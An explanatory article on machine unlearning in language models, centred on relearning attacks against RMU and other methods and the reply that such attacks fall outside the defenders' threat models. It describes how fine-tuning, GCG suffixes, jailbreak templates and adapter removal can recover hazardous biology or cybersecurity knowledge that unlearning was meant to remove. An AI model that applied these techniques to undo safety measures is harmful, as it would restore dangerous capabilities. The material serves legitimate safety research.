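# Relearning attacks on machine unlearning and the reply that they fall outside the threat model

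## Unlearning, relearning attacks and threat models

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge. Researchers first studied it as a way to honour requests to delete personal data. More recently they have applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in the hope of removing knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A relearning attack tries to undo this. The attacker trains the unlearned model a little further on a small amount of data, and the removed knowledge returns, including knowledge that the data does not contain.

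### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network made of layers, each with many simple computing units. A unit takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. The weights are stored in the model and stay the same from one input to the next. Zephyr-7B, an open model used in many unlearning experiments, has about seven billion of them. Activations are the numbers that the units pass on while the model processes a particular text. One layer's activations for one word form a long list of numbers, or vector, which has a direction and a length, like an arrow.

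*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes how training sets a model's weights. Training starts from random weights and computes a loss, which measures how far the model's prediction is from the right answer. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After enough repetitions, the weights hold grammar, facts and skills, but no weight holds a particular fact in a form that anyone can look up and delete.

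Fine-tuning is further training that starts from a trained model's weights and uses far fewer examples than the original training. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, or to adapt a model to a specialist task. Most unlearning methods for language models are forms of fine-tuning, and so are relearning attacks.

### From deletion requests to hazardous knowledge

In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, Cao and Yang (2015) gave several reasons for wanting a system to forget. Users may worry about their privacy, and operators of anomaly detectors may need to remove examples that an attacker added to the training data. The privacy motive soon gained more legal force through Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people demand that an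 organisation erase their personal data on certain grounds, such as withdrawn consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) lists erasure among the most frequently exercised data rights in a review by its staff and 32 supervisory authorities.

Article 17 does not mention trained models. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), machine-learning researchers often read it as covering them, though that reading is still open to debate. If it does cover them, compliance is hard. Deleting a row from a database doesn't change the other rows, but each step of training builds on all the steps before it, so one early example affects every later step. Bourtoule and colleagues add that nobody has an efficient way to measure how a single example changed the weights of a large network.

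The sure way to remove the influence of data from a model is to retrain it from scratch without that data, which researchers call exact unlearning. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data on which the model should perform as well as before. Because training involves chance, two runs on the same data give different weights. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore count a procedure as unlearning if training on a data point and then unlearning it produces the same distribution of models as never training on it.

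Fully retraining a large model takes a lot of computation. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the amount needed with SISA, which splits the training data into shards, trains one model on each and combines their predictions. When somebody asks for deletion, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held that person's data. This was 4.63 and 2.45 times faster than retraining everything on two simple tasks. On ImageNet, a harder image-recognition task, it was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points, though starting from a pre-trained model recovered most of the loss. SISA also has to be in place before training begins, so it can't be applied to a language model that was trained without it.

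Approximate unlearning starts from the existing model and adjusts its weights, aiming to end up close to what retraining would have given. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025) gives a formal version, borrowed from the mathematics of privacy. Let μ be the distribution of models that retraining on the retain set would produce, and ν the distribution that the unlearning procedure produces. The two are (ε, δ)-close if, for every set of possible outcomes *B*,

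$$\mu(B) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\nu(B) + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \nu(B) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mu(B) + \delta .$$

ε limits the proportional difference between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small extra margin. When both are zero, the unlearning is exact.

The methods commonly used for language models have no such bound. In *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, an expert report for the European board, Shrishak (2025) writes that approximate methods need less computation than exact ones but lack strong guarantees, and that developers check them through proxy measures such as accuracy on the forget set. Bogen and colleagues go further and say that most so-called unlearning of generative models makes unwanted outputs less likely without trying to guarantee that the data has been removed from the weights.

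The dispute depends on the difference between erasing knowledge and suppressing it. Erased knowledge is no longer in the weights, whereas suppressed knowledge is still there but does not reach the output. An ordinary quiz cannot distinguish the two, because the model gets the question wrong in either case.

Even retraining a model without chosen documents does not always keep it from learning what was in them. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because those pictures included people's holiday photographs from Disney World.

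That gap matters more for hazardous knowledge than for privacy. A deletion request usually concerns identifiable records, whereas nobody can list every document that contributes to what a model knows about virology. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning for this reason. They argue that a model might rebuild a dangerous capability by combining harmless facts that developers had good reason to keep. The safety researchers who took up unlearning knew that they were trying to remove a whole field of knowledge, and hoped that unlearning a sample of texts from the field would remove the rest.

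### How RMU works

The best-known attempt of this kind is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with a test of hazardous knowledge. RMU changes the activations partway through the network, whereas most earlier methods change the probabilities that a model gives to its answers.

The procedure uses two copies of the model, a frozen reference and one that training will change. The developer picks a layer, *ℓ*, fairly early in the network and draws a random unit vector **u**, which stays fixed throughout. The developer also chooses a number *c*, which sets the length of the target vector *c***u**.

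Next the developer runs hazardous text from the forget set through the changing copy. For every token, the forget loss measures the squared distance between the activations at layer *ℓ* and the target *c***u**, then averages over the text:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{n_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2\right]$$

Here *M*(*t*) denotes the activations at layer *ℓ* when the model reads token *t*, and *n* is the number of tokens in the text. Lowering this loss moves the activations for all hazardous passages, whatever their topic, towards the same arbitrary point.

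On its own, that would soon damage the model's handling of all text. The developer therefore runs harmless text from the retain set through both copies, and the retain loss penalises any drift of the changing copy away from the frozen one:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{n_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert^2\right]$$

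Training then minimises a weighted sum of the two,

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{retain}},$$

in which a larger α gives more protection to ordinary abilities. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues set *c* to 6.5 and α to 1,200.

The last step is to choose which weights to update. Li and colleagues found it sufficient to update layer *ℓ* and the two layers just before it. For Zephyr-7B, *ℓ* is 7, so they update layers 5, 6 and 7 and leave all other layers unchanged.

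According to Li and colleagues, this stops a model from answering because later layers struggle to process activations that have grown far too large. In Yi-34B, a bigger model, they found that activations for hazardous text grew sharply after about 200 training steps, while those for harmless biology and computing text stayed roughly the same size. The history of the method fits this account. An earlier version of the paper described a predecessor, CUT, that steered activations towards those of a novice in the subject. Further experiments showed that the direction hardly mattered and that the method worked because the activations grew, so the team replaced the novice direction with a random one.

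The choice of texts also matters for relearning, because related but harmless text brought knowledge back even during unlearning. For biology, the forget set consists of research papers that the question writers had drawn on, and for cybersecurity it consists of passages from GitHub. Li and colleagues collected harmless text on the same subjects for the retain set, but RMU worked better with general Wikipedia articles, which did not reteach the model the unlearned material, so they used those instead.

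Three other training methods often appear beside RMU in experiments. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to raise the model's prediction error on the forget set. Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Negative Preference Optimization*, also makes forget-set answers less likely, but it makes smaller updates on each example as the model unlearns it, which slows the collapse into gibberish that gradient ascent tends to cause. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a safety-training method, shows the model a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) notes that NPO needs no preferred answer.

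### Measuring what a model has lost

Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, WMDP, to measure hazardous knowledge without publishing any. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions written by subject experts: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. The questions cover knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge or leads up to it, and the experts removed any questions they judged sensitive. To check that the public questions were a good proxy, the team withheld 122 sensitive biology questions and tested Zephyr-7B on them. It scored about the same on these as on the public biology set, before and after unlearning with RMU.

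The usual check on side effects is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question that covers school, university and professional subjects. A method that wiped out all knowledge would do very well on WMDP and fail here. Li and colleagues also used MT-Bench, which scores the quality of a model's conversation. Their results for Zephyr-7B, with accuracy in per cent, compare RMU with three older methods:

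| Zephyr-7B | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| After LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 | 1.00 |
| After SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 | 1.43 |
| After SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.48 |
| After RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 7.10 |

In RMU's main result, biology accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, only about six points above guessing, while MMLU accuracy fell by one point. The older methods removed less and did far more damage. The comparison somewhat favors RMU, since SCRUB and SSD were designed for image classifiers and the team had to adapt them.

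The small average loss on MMLU also obscures large losses in some subjects. The model's accuracy fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on virology, which is no better than chance, and from 65.0% to 45.0% on computer security. On college biology it fell only about five points. RMU had evidently damaged knowledge related to its target, including introductory material that Li and colleagues would have liked to keep.

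*TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), uses 200 authors invented by GPT-4, which also wrote 20 questions and answers about each. Models are trained on all 200, and the task is to make them forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors while remembering the rest. Because the authors are fictitious, the models cannot have learned about them from any other data. Researchers can therefore train a second model without the forgotten authors and measure how closely the unlearned model resembles it.

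Maini and colleagues make that comparison with a statistical test of how strongly each model favours true answers over false ones. Even on the smallest forget set, the test easily distinguished models unlearned with any of their four baseline methods, including gradient ascent, from a model never trained on the authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. WMDP has no equivalent model for comparison, because nobody has a copy of Zephyr-7B that learned everything except hazardous biology. A low WMDP score therefore shows that the model answers badly, but not whether the knowledge is gone.

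### Threat models

A threat model describes the attacker a defence is meant to stop, in terms of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. For example, the maker of a bicycle lock may have in mind a thief who wants to ride the bicycle away (goal), recognises the type of lock but has no key (knowledge), can reach it on a public street (access), and has bolt cutters and two minutes (budget). A thief with a power saw and an undisturbed hour will get through, which is a fair criticism of the lock if it was sold as unbreakable but a weak one if it was sold to deter opportunists.

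An attacker targeting an unlearned model aims to recover the removed knowledge, and may or may not know which unlearning method the developer used. The attacker's resources are computing power, skill and data. An attacker who already has a large library of hazardous texts has less need for the model.

The attacker's access to the model varies most. With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as the user of a commercial chatbot does. White-box access lets the attacker read and change the weights and activations. Some companies offer a fine-tuning API, an intermediate form of access that lets customers train the company's model on their own data without receiving the weights. An open-weight model gives everyone white-box access, because anyone can download, run and fine-tune it. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), developers cannot recall such a model after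 release, and users can bypass its safeguards by fine-tuning. A relearning attack requires either the weights or a fine-tuning API.

According to Barez and colleagues, several groups have found that fine-tuning a model on a few examples can restore unlearned knowledge. Critics infer that unlearning methods suppress knowledge rather than erase it, and that the word "unlearning" is an overstatement. Some developers of these methods reply that such attacks fall outside their threat model. Li and colleagues, for example, had in mind a company that keeps its weights private and applies RMU just before deploying the model. The two sides disagree about whether this reply sets a fair limit on what was claimed for the methods or avoids a test that the methods should pass.

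## Writing down what was claimed and which attacker it covers

A developer who dismisses a relearning attack as out of scope is relying on an earlier promise, so the first step in judging the dispute is to write that promise down. The record should state whether the developer promised erasure or only that a certain kind of attacker cannot get at the knowledge. It should also include that attacker's access and budget, whether the developer or the attacker trains the model last, the kind of release the developer had in mind, and the date on which the developer stated these limits. The date matters because people can learn from limits published with the method where not to rely on it, but a developer may add later limits to exclude an attack that has already worked.

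For RMU, Li and colleagues supplied most of these entries in April 2024, in the fourth version of their paper:

| Entry | RMU |
|---|---|
| Property promised | Removal of hazardous knowledge, with a concession that RMU may only obscure it |
| Attacker's access | An API that returns text and token scores, and may accept fine-tuning jobs |
| Attacker's budget | No stated limit |
| Order of operations | The customer fine-tunes, then the provider unlearns and serves the model |
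| Kind of release | Mainly private weights, with a weaker claim for published weights |
| Date of the scope | The same paper as the method |

### Removal or concealment

Li and colleagues present unlearning as an answer to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its training to refuse harmful requests. They argue that a jailbreak gains an attacker nothing if the model no longer has the harmful knowledge. This argument holds only if the knowledge is erased, or at least hidden so well that no prompt can recover it.

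They looked for hidden knowledge with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the right answer from a model's activations, even when the model itself gets the question wrong. The team trained probes at every layer of the unlearned models on half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions, then tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than guessing. The team concluded that RMU "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially".

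The test does not fully support that conclusion. Probes read activations, which RMU distorts, so a probe can fail even if the layers that RMU leaves unchanged still hold the facts.

The team also tried an attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of tokens, usually nonsense, that makes a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. It succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps. After RMU, the model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one A100 graphics processor (GPU). RMU clearly made this attack harder, but the team describes the experiment as qualitative, and it used only one biology question and one cybersecurity question, which is too few to show that no prompt will work.

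Immediately after this result, Li and colleagues write that, because they unlearned from only three layers, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it from the model". A fair record includes both this sentence and the earlier one about masking, since quoting either alone could misrepresent the paper. The experiments support the weaker claim that linear probes and a GCG search on two questions could not recover the knowledge, but they do not establish that it was erased.

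### Who trains the model last

After that concession, Li and colleagues mention a fine-tuning test in their appendix and add that "finetuning after unlearning is not covered by our threat model". They justify this exclusion by the order in which unlearning and fine-tuning happen.

Suppose a company offers a fine-tuning API, and a malicious customer uploads hazardous text. The company trains a copy of its model on the text, and the copy now has at least as much knowledge of dangerous biology as the original. Before giving the customer access, the company runs RMU on the copy with its own forget set and checks the result. A relearning attack needs fine-tuning to come after unlearning, but here the company unlearns after every round of fine-tuning, before it serves the new version.

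Now suppose that the company runs RMU only once, on the model it offers for fine-tuning, and serves each customer's fine-tuned model as it is. The weights are still private, but each customer now trains after the unlearning and can carry out a relearning attack through the API. So a record that a method is for closed models should also state when the provider unlearns, because a closed model's exposure to relearning can depend on that timing.

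The case for unlearning over its main alternative, filtering hazardous text out of the training data, also depends largely on the order of operations. Li and colleagues object to filtering because attackers can put the information back through fine-tuning. The same objection applies to a model that has been through RMU. But a provider can repeat unlearning after a customer's fine-tuning, whereas filtering happens once, before training. Against an attacker who can fine-tune, unlearning has this advantage only if the provider actually repeats it after the fine-tuning.

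#### What the provider has to do

The provider needs a new unlearning run for every customer's model, and another each time a customer trains further. The computation is manageable for small models. Li and colleagues tried runs of 150, 300 and 500 weight updates, confined to three layers. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) proposes an unlearning method and times it against RMU and others on a single H100 GPU. RMU took 1.6 minutes on a model with one billion weights and a small forget set, and 47 minutes on a model with seven billion weights and 889 news articles to forget. At 47 minutes per run, a provider with 1,000 newly tuned models a day would need about 33 such GPUs running continuously, and more for larger models.

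Checking the results is harder to automate. The settings that worked for Li and colleagues differed widely between models. RMU's target vector had a length of 300 for Yi-34B but 6.5 for Zephyr-7B. Settings chosen for a base model may well suit a copy that a customer has tuned lightly, but the provider cannot know this without testing each copy. The test has to cover the abilities the customer paid for as well as the knowledge the provider wants removed. CUT, the predecessor of RMU, reduced Yi-34B's accuracy on the computer security part of MMLU from 84% to 46%, a loss that a security firm would notice if it had fine-tuned the model to defend its network.

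For such customers, Li and colleagues propose structured access. Ordinary users get the unlearned model, while approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, can work with the original under strict guidelines. The provider has to verify who its customers are and what they intend, as a bank does. It also has to store and protect the original model, which still contains the hazardous knowledge.

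The forget set also limits the protection. Li and colleagues unlearned biology and cybersecurity but not chemistry, because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to ordinary abilities. When they applied CUT to Zephyr-7B, biology accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while chemistry accuracy fell only from 44.2% to 40.5%. If a customer taught the model dangerous chemistry through the API, a final unlearning run with the same forget set would probably leave most of that knowledge in place.

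The paper's main experiments do not test the full sequence. Li and colleagues applied RMU to three publicly released chat models, none of which an attacker had first trained on hazardous text. RMU would probably work on a customer's copy as it does on the original, because it distorts activations for hazardous text no matter where the model learned the material. But a customer could choose training data meant to make the later unlearning fail, and these experiments do not measure how well RMU would work in that case.

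Repeated unlearning may also degrade a model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues removed sets of news articles from a model in successive rounds and gave it a combined score from 0 to 1 for forgetting the articles and retaining what it should. With PDU, a competing method, the score fell from 0.58 to 0.02 after two rounds, while with their own method it stayed between 0.52 and 0.55 through four. They did not alternate unlearning with customer fine-tuning, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that a provider should not assume a method that works once will work repeatedly.

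#### When the provider loses the last turn

None of this is available once the weights are public, because the developer has no later chance to unlearn. Li and colleagues accept this, writing that malicious actors can "trivially" put unlearned information back into a model whose weights anyone can download. The same applies if a provider gives a customer a tuned model to run on their own computers.

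Theft has a similar effect, because a thief can fine-tune the unlearned copy without supervision. If the thief takes the original instead, fine-tuning is unnecessary because nothing has been removed from that copy. Structured access and repeated unlearning both give the provider a reason to keep the original, so the argument from the order of operations depends on protecting the weights well, as well as on a working unlearning method.

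### What the paper claims for open models

The entry for the kind of release is not simple for RMU, because Li and colleagues do not confine the method to private models throughout. Their discussion begins with the claim that unlearning on WMDP "mitigates risk for both closed-source and open-source models". They explain that developers of open models can remove hazardous knowledge before publishing the weights, which makes the models harder to misuse "out of the box". They then say that this does not prevent relearning, and leave that problem to future work.

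With its qualifications, the claim is narrow. It covers people who download a model and question it without changing it, but not people who train it. Some attackers do only question the model, and Li and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that unlearning should help most against attackers with little skill. But the opening sentence alone is broader than the explanation supports, and a developer who read only that sentence could easily publish an unlearned model believing it was safe.

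Li and colleagues had already tested this case and describe the experiment in an appendix. They used Mistral-7B, the base model for Zephyr-7B, because Zephyr's training as an assistant made it difficult to fine-tune on plain text. After unlearning cybersecurity from Mistral, they fine-tuned it on cybersecurity text until its prediction error stopped falling, and its performance on the WMDP cybersecurity questions recovered. They conclude in the caption to the results that "RMU does not mitigate risks from open-source models". This contradicts the opening sentence of their discussion, and only the statement in the caption is backed by an experiment.

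The test covers only one model and one subject, and its results come from the first release of the paper, when the method was still CUT. It also does not show how little fine-tuning an attacker would need, because the team trained until the error levelled off.

The two versions of the appendix also differ on the training text. The version written for CUT gives the cybersecurity retain corpus, ordinary material on topics such as databases and operating systems, while the version written for RMU gives the forget corpus, which is about hacking. If harmless computing text brought back the answers to questions about hacking, the knowledge must have survived in the weights, but if the team used the hacking text itself, the model might have learned the subject again. The later RMU version is presumably a correction. If so, the test shows that the defence fails against fine-tuning but does not show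 why.

In both versions, Li and colleagues say their work focuses on closed models. They therefore set this limit when they published the method, not in response to outside attacks.

Nathaniel Li, the paper's lead author, later gave much the same account to researchers who had tested RMU against a wider range of attackers. He said the paper had mostly been about a fine-tuning API, where the attacker tunes the base model and the defender can still unlearn afterwards, so the team had examined only probes and GCG. Li welcomed the new tests and did not dispute their results.

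Li was also unsure whether RMU should still count as an unlearning method or as a robust form of refusal. Later researchers had extended RMU to other kinds of harm under the name "circuit breaking", which means disrupting a model's internal processing when it heads towards harmful output. Li thought this description might suit RMU better. The comment matches the paper on the attacker and the order of operations, but it goes further than the paper's "perhaps" on the property promised, so a careful record would list that change as a later revision with its own date.

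### Two later claims

Papers from 2026 show how much the entries can vary between methods called unlearning. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, consider a company that has fine-tuned a model on data from several owners, some of whom now want their data removed. Their method, DareU, is meant to produce a model that approximates one retrained without that data. They train a classifier to guess which owner's data a response draws on. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the model, giving it a higher score for responses that the classifier does not trace to the owners who asked for removal.

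This promise changes what counts as success. On TOFU, the test with invented authors, Lu and colleagues measured the overlap between a model's answers and the original answers about the forgotten authors. It was 0.91 before unlearning and 0.41 after DareU, close to the 0.38 of a retrained model. Another method, which teaches the model to reply that it doesn't know, lowered the overlap to 0.03. That would be an excellent result for hazardous knowledge, but it fails here because a model that had never seen the data would guess rather than refuse, and because the refusals could reveal which owners had asked for removal.

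DareU came less close to its goal on a collection of scientific abstracts. Lu and colleagues ran a membership inference attack, which is meant to detect whether a given text was in the training data. A score of 0.5 means the attack does no better than guessing, and 1 means it is always right. The attack scored 0.91 on the original Llama-2 model, 0.88 after DareU and 0.58 on a retrained model. By this measure, the unlearned model was still much closer to the original than to the retrained model it was supposed to resemble.

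Even if a developer names no attacker, claiming that an unlearned model is close to one that never saw the data implies that both should need about the same amount of fine-tuning to learn that data. If the unlearned model learns it much faster, it has kept some information from the original training.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues did run a relearning test on their own method, also called BLADE, and reported that it failed. BLADE works by making a model uncertain. At each position in a forget-set text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the spread of these probabilities, or entropy, is greatest when all tokens are equally likely. With *V* tokens in the vocabulary, the maximum is log *V*. BLADE minimises

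$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\bigl(0,\ \tau\log V - H(p_t)\bigr),$$

where *H*(*p*) is the entropy at position *t*, *N* is the number of tokens in the text and τ is 0.7. Once the entropy at a position reaches 70% of the maximum, the loss there is zero and BLADE stops pushing. Before each forgetting step, it takes three steps of ordinary training on the retain set to repair damage.

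BLADE makes all these changes in adapters, which are small matrices added to the original weights, and keeps the original weights frozen. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues list this as a practical advantage because a developer can restore the old model by switching the adapters off. It also settles part of what the record should say, because the original weights still hold everything they held before, even though the "E" in BLADE stands for erasure. An attacker who obtained those weights with the adapters as a separate file could remove the adapters without any fine-tuning. A developer could prevent this by merging the adapters into the weights before release, but that would not prevent relearning.

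Toufikuzzaman and colleagues mainly consider an attacker who uses an API and rephrases questions to draw out forgotten content. BLADE did well against such users on TOFU. Two jailbreak templates succeeded in only 2% to 3% of attempts, and GCG worked on at most 8% of the 25 questions they tried. In an appendix, they also test an attacker who fine-tunes the model on the forget set, which they call a strictly stronger threat model.

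They trained unlearned models of one and three billion weights once through the forget set, which held 40, 200 or 400 questions with answers. To score the result they used the harmonic mean of three numbers: the model's usefulness on other questions (*U*), one minus the probability it gives to the forgotten answers (*P*), and one minus its overlap with those answers (*R*):

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{U} + \dfrac{1}{1-P} + \dfrac{1}{1-R}}.$$

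A harmonic mean is low if any one of its parts is low, so a model that remembers everything scores badly however useful it is. After relearning, BLADE's score fell by 69% on average and PDU's by 61%.

Other results from the same paper help to interpret the 69% fall, which is not itself a recovery rate. For the smaller model and the smallest forget set, BLADE scored 0.81 before the attack, so a 69% fall would leave it at 0.25. SimNPO, another method in the comparison, scored 0.24 without any attack. It had hardly worked, since the model still gave the supposedly forgotten answers an average probability of 0.86. One pass of fine-tuning may therefore have undone most of what BLADE achieved. But the score also includes usefulness, so some of the fall could reflect lost usefulness instead. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

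Toufikuzzaman and colleagues state BLADE's limits more consistently than the RMU paper states its own. They say BLADE resists black-box extraction but not relearning. They attribute this weakness to training that pushes the model only just far enough to remove traces of the data, with no safety margin. They also say they have not tested BLADE on removing knowledge of a whole field, such as dangerous biology.

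They write that the stronger attacker, who uses relearning, needs white-box access and the original forget data. But an attacker could use a fine-tuning API instead of the weights if the provider applied unlearning before offering the API. How hard the forget data is to get depends on its content. A stranger is unlikely to have someone's medical records, but one of the benchmarks on which BLADE performed best involves unlearning the Harry Potter books, which any attacker can buy.

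The test also does not show how much of the recovered knowledge BLADE had failed to remove. Fine-tuning on 40 questions and answers would teach them to many models, including one that had never seen them. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues show that both BLADE and PDU are vulnerable by comparing the two. To separate old knowledge from new, they would have to give a retrained model the same fine-tuning and compare the results.

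## Testing whether fine-tuning recovers old knowledge or teaches it anew

An unlearned model that answers correctly after fine-tuning on its forget set may have kept the knowledge or learned it again, so this result alone does not show whether unlearning erased the knowledge. Researchers distinguish the two explanations by fine-tuning on data that does not contain the answers, or by giving the same fine-tuning to a model that never had the knowledge.

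Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define exactly what erasure would mean. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let *Y* be the correct answer, θ the weights after the original training and *U* the unlearning procedure. If history had gone differently and the answer were 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the fact if the weights it leaves behind give no clue as to which answer was true:

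$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this for a large model, but a relearning test can show that it is not zero. If fine-tuning on data that reveals nothing about *Y* leads the model to give the right answers, the information must have come from the weights. If the model still answers badly, the question stays open, because a better attack might succeed.

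### Choosing the fine-tuning data

Researchers have used five kinds of data, each with its own weak point:

| Fine-tuning data | What it means if the knowledge returns | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The forget set | An attacker who has the material can undo the unlearning | The model learned the material again |
| Related public text | The model supplies details that the text lacks | The text contained answers or strong hints |
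| Independent facts of the same kind | Facts outside the fine-tuning data were still in the weights | The facts were not really independent |
| The retain set | An attacker needs no hazardous text | The two sets overlap in subject matter |
| Unrelated text | Almost any further training disturbs the unlearning | Fine-tuning repaired general damage to the model |

When fine-tuning recovers removed knowledge, it is stronger evidence that unlearning left the knowledge in the model if the fine-tuning data is less related to it. Failing to recover the knowledge with unrelated text is weaker evidence that it is gone, because related text may still bring it back.

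The choice of fine-tuning text also affects who could carry out the attack. Few people have a collection of hazardous virology papers, but anyone can download Wikipedia articles. If ordinary text is enough, a customer who fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose could undo the unlearning by accident.

### Related public text

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning on harmless background text could bring back what a model had unlearned. They considered one attacker who downloads the weights and another who fine-tunes the model through an API. Neither has the original model or the whole forget set. The second attacker resembles the customer Li and colleagues had in mind for RMU, except that nobody repeats the unlearning after the fine-tuning.

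The main experiment used WMDP. Hu's team unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity from Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B with five methods. They picked 15 WMDP questions, looked for public articles on the things these questions mention, and had GPT-4 write general background on them, with a second pass to remove any answers. After fine-tuning on this text, the models answered 70 WMDP questions in their own words, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10. These are the average scores for Zephyr-7B, together with its scores on MT-Bench, the test of general conversation:

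| Unlearning method | WMDP answers, unlearned | WMDP answers, relearned | MT-Bench, unlearned | MT-Bench, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.27 | 6.20 | 4.70 | 7.12 |
| Gradient difference | 1.29 | 6.13 | 1.10 | 7.00 |
| KL minimisation | 2.19 | 6.14 | 4.88 | 7.13 |
| NPO | 1.29 | 4.97 | 3.59 | 7.01 |
| SCRUB | 1.06 | 5.87 | 2.85 | 7.13 |

The original model scored 5.92 on the WMDP questions and 7.33 on MT-Bench. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, while KL minimisation combines gradient ascent with a penalty when the model's predictions on that set differ from the original model's.

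All five models regained most of their score on the hazardous questions, but some of that gain is probably not recovered knowledge. The low MT-Bench scores show that unlearning had damaged the models' ability to write a sensible reply on any subject. Fine-tuning repaired this ability too, which will raise a model's score on every kind of question. GPT-4 also gave credit for vague answers. One relearned model earned 6 out of 10 for a general essay on smart home security, while the original model's more specific answer had earned 7.

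Two other experiments in the same paper are more convincing because they include a model that never had the knowledge. In the first, Hu and colleagues trained a Llama-2 model to memorise passages from a Harry Potter novel, then unlearned them by gradient ascent. They gave the model the first half of a passage and scored the overlap between its continuation and the real one from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.84 before unlearning and 0.19 after it. Fine-tuning on a GPT-4 summary of the three main characters, which contained none of the memorised text, raised it to 0.78. The same fine-tuning left the overlap at 0.14 for a Llama-2 model that had not memorised the passages. A character summary doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct a novel's sentences, so the unlearned model must still have had them in its weights.

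The second experiment used TOFU's invented authors. The attacker fine-tuned an unlearned model on text that named one book by each of ten authors, then asked it for their other books. After light unlearning, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. After 30 steps of unlearning, it recovered missing titles for one to four of the ten authors, depending on how long the fine-tuning lasted. A model trained only on the attacker's text never produced a missing title.

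The topic of the text also mattered. After gradient ascent, Zephyr-7B scored 24.7% on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, no better than guessing. Fine-tuning on background text in English raised the score to 47.8%, and similar text in German raised it to 43.8%, but gibberish left it at 25.1%. So, at least for gradient ascent, disturbing the weights was not enough by itself to recover the answers.

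### Independent facts of the same kind

Background text may contain hints that a filter misses. Deeb and Roger reduce this risk by using facts that have little to do with one another. They unlearn all of the facts, fine-tune the model on some, and test it on the others. Knowing when Pac-Man came out does not help anyone work out when Juan Carlos became King of Spain, so if fine-tuning on the first date brings back the second, the second was probably still in the weights.

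They used four collections:

- dates of major events in the twentieth century
- MMLU questions, grouped so that the groups share little information
- 785 WMDP questions that remained after they removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill
- random birth years for people with randomly generated names.

They cut each collection into five parts of 157 facts, fine-tuned on four parts and tested on the fifth. They worked mostly on Llama 3 8B, with three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference, and training on random wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on the retain set. They applied unlearning to plain sentences but fine-tuned and tested with multiple-choice questions, since unlearning should remove a fact and not just one way of writing it.

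After fine-tuning, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy of the identically fine-tuned original model on the three collections it knew from its original training. Fine-tuning the original as well was a sensible precaution, because practice with multiple-choice questions can raise any model's score. Even when the pair applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, fine-tuning brought back much of the accuracy on historical dates.

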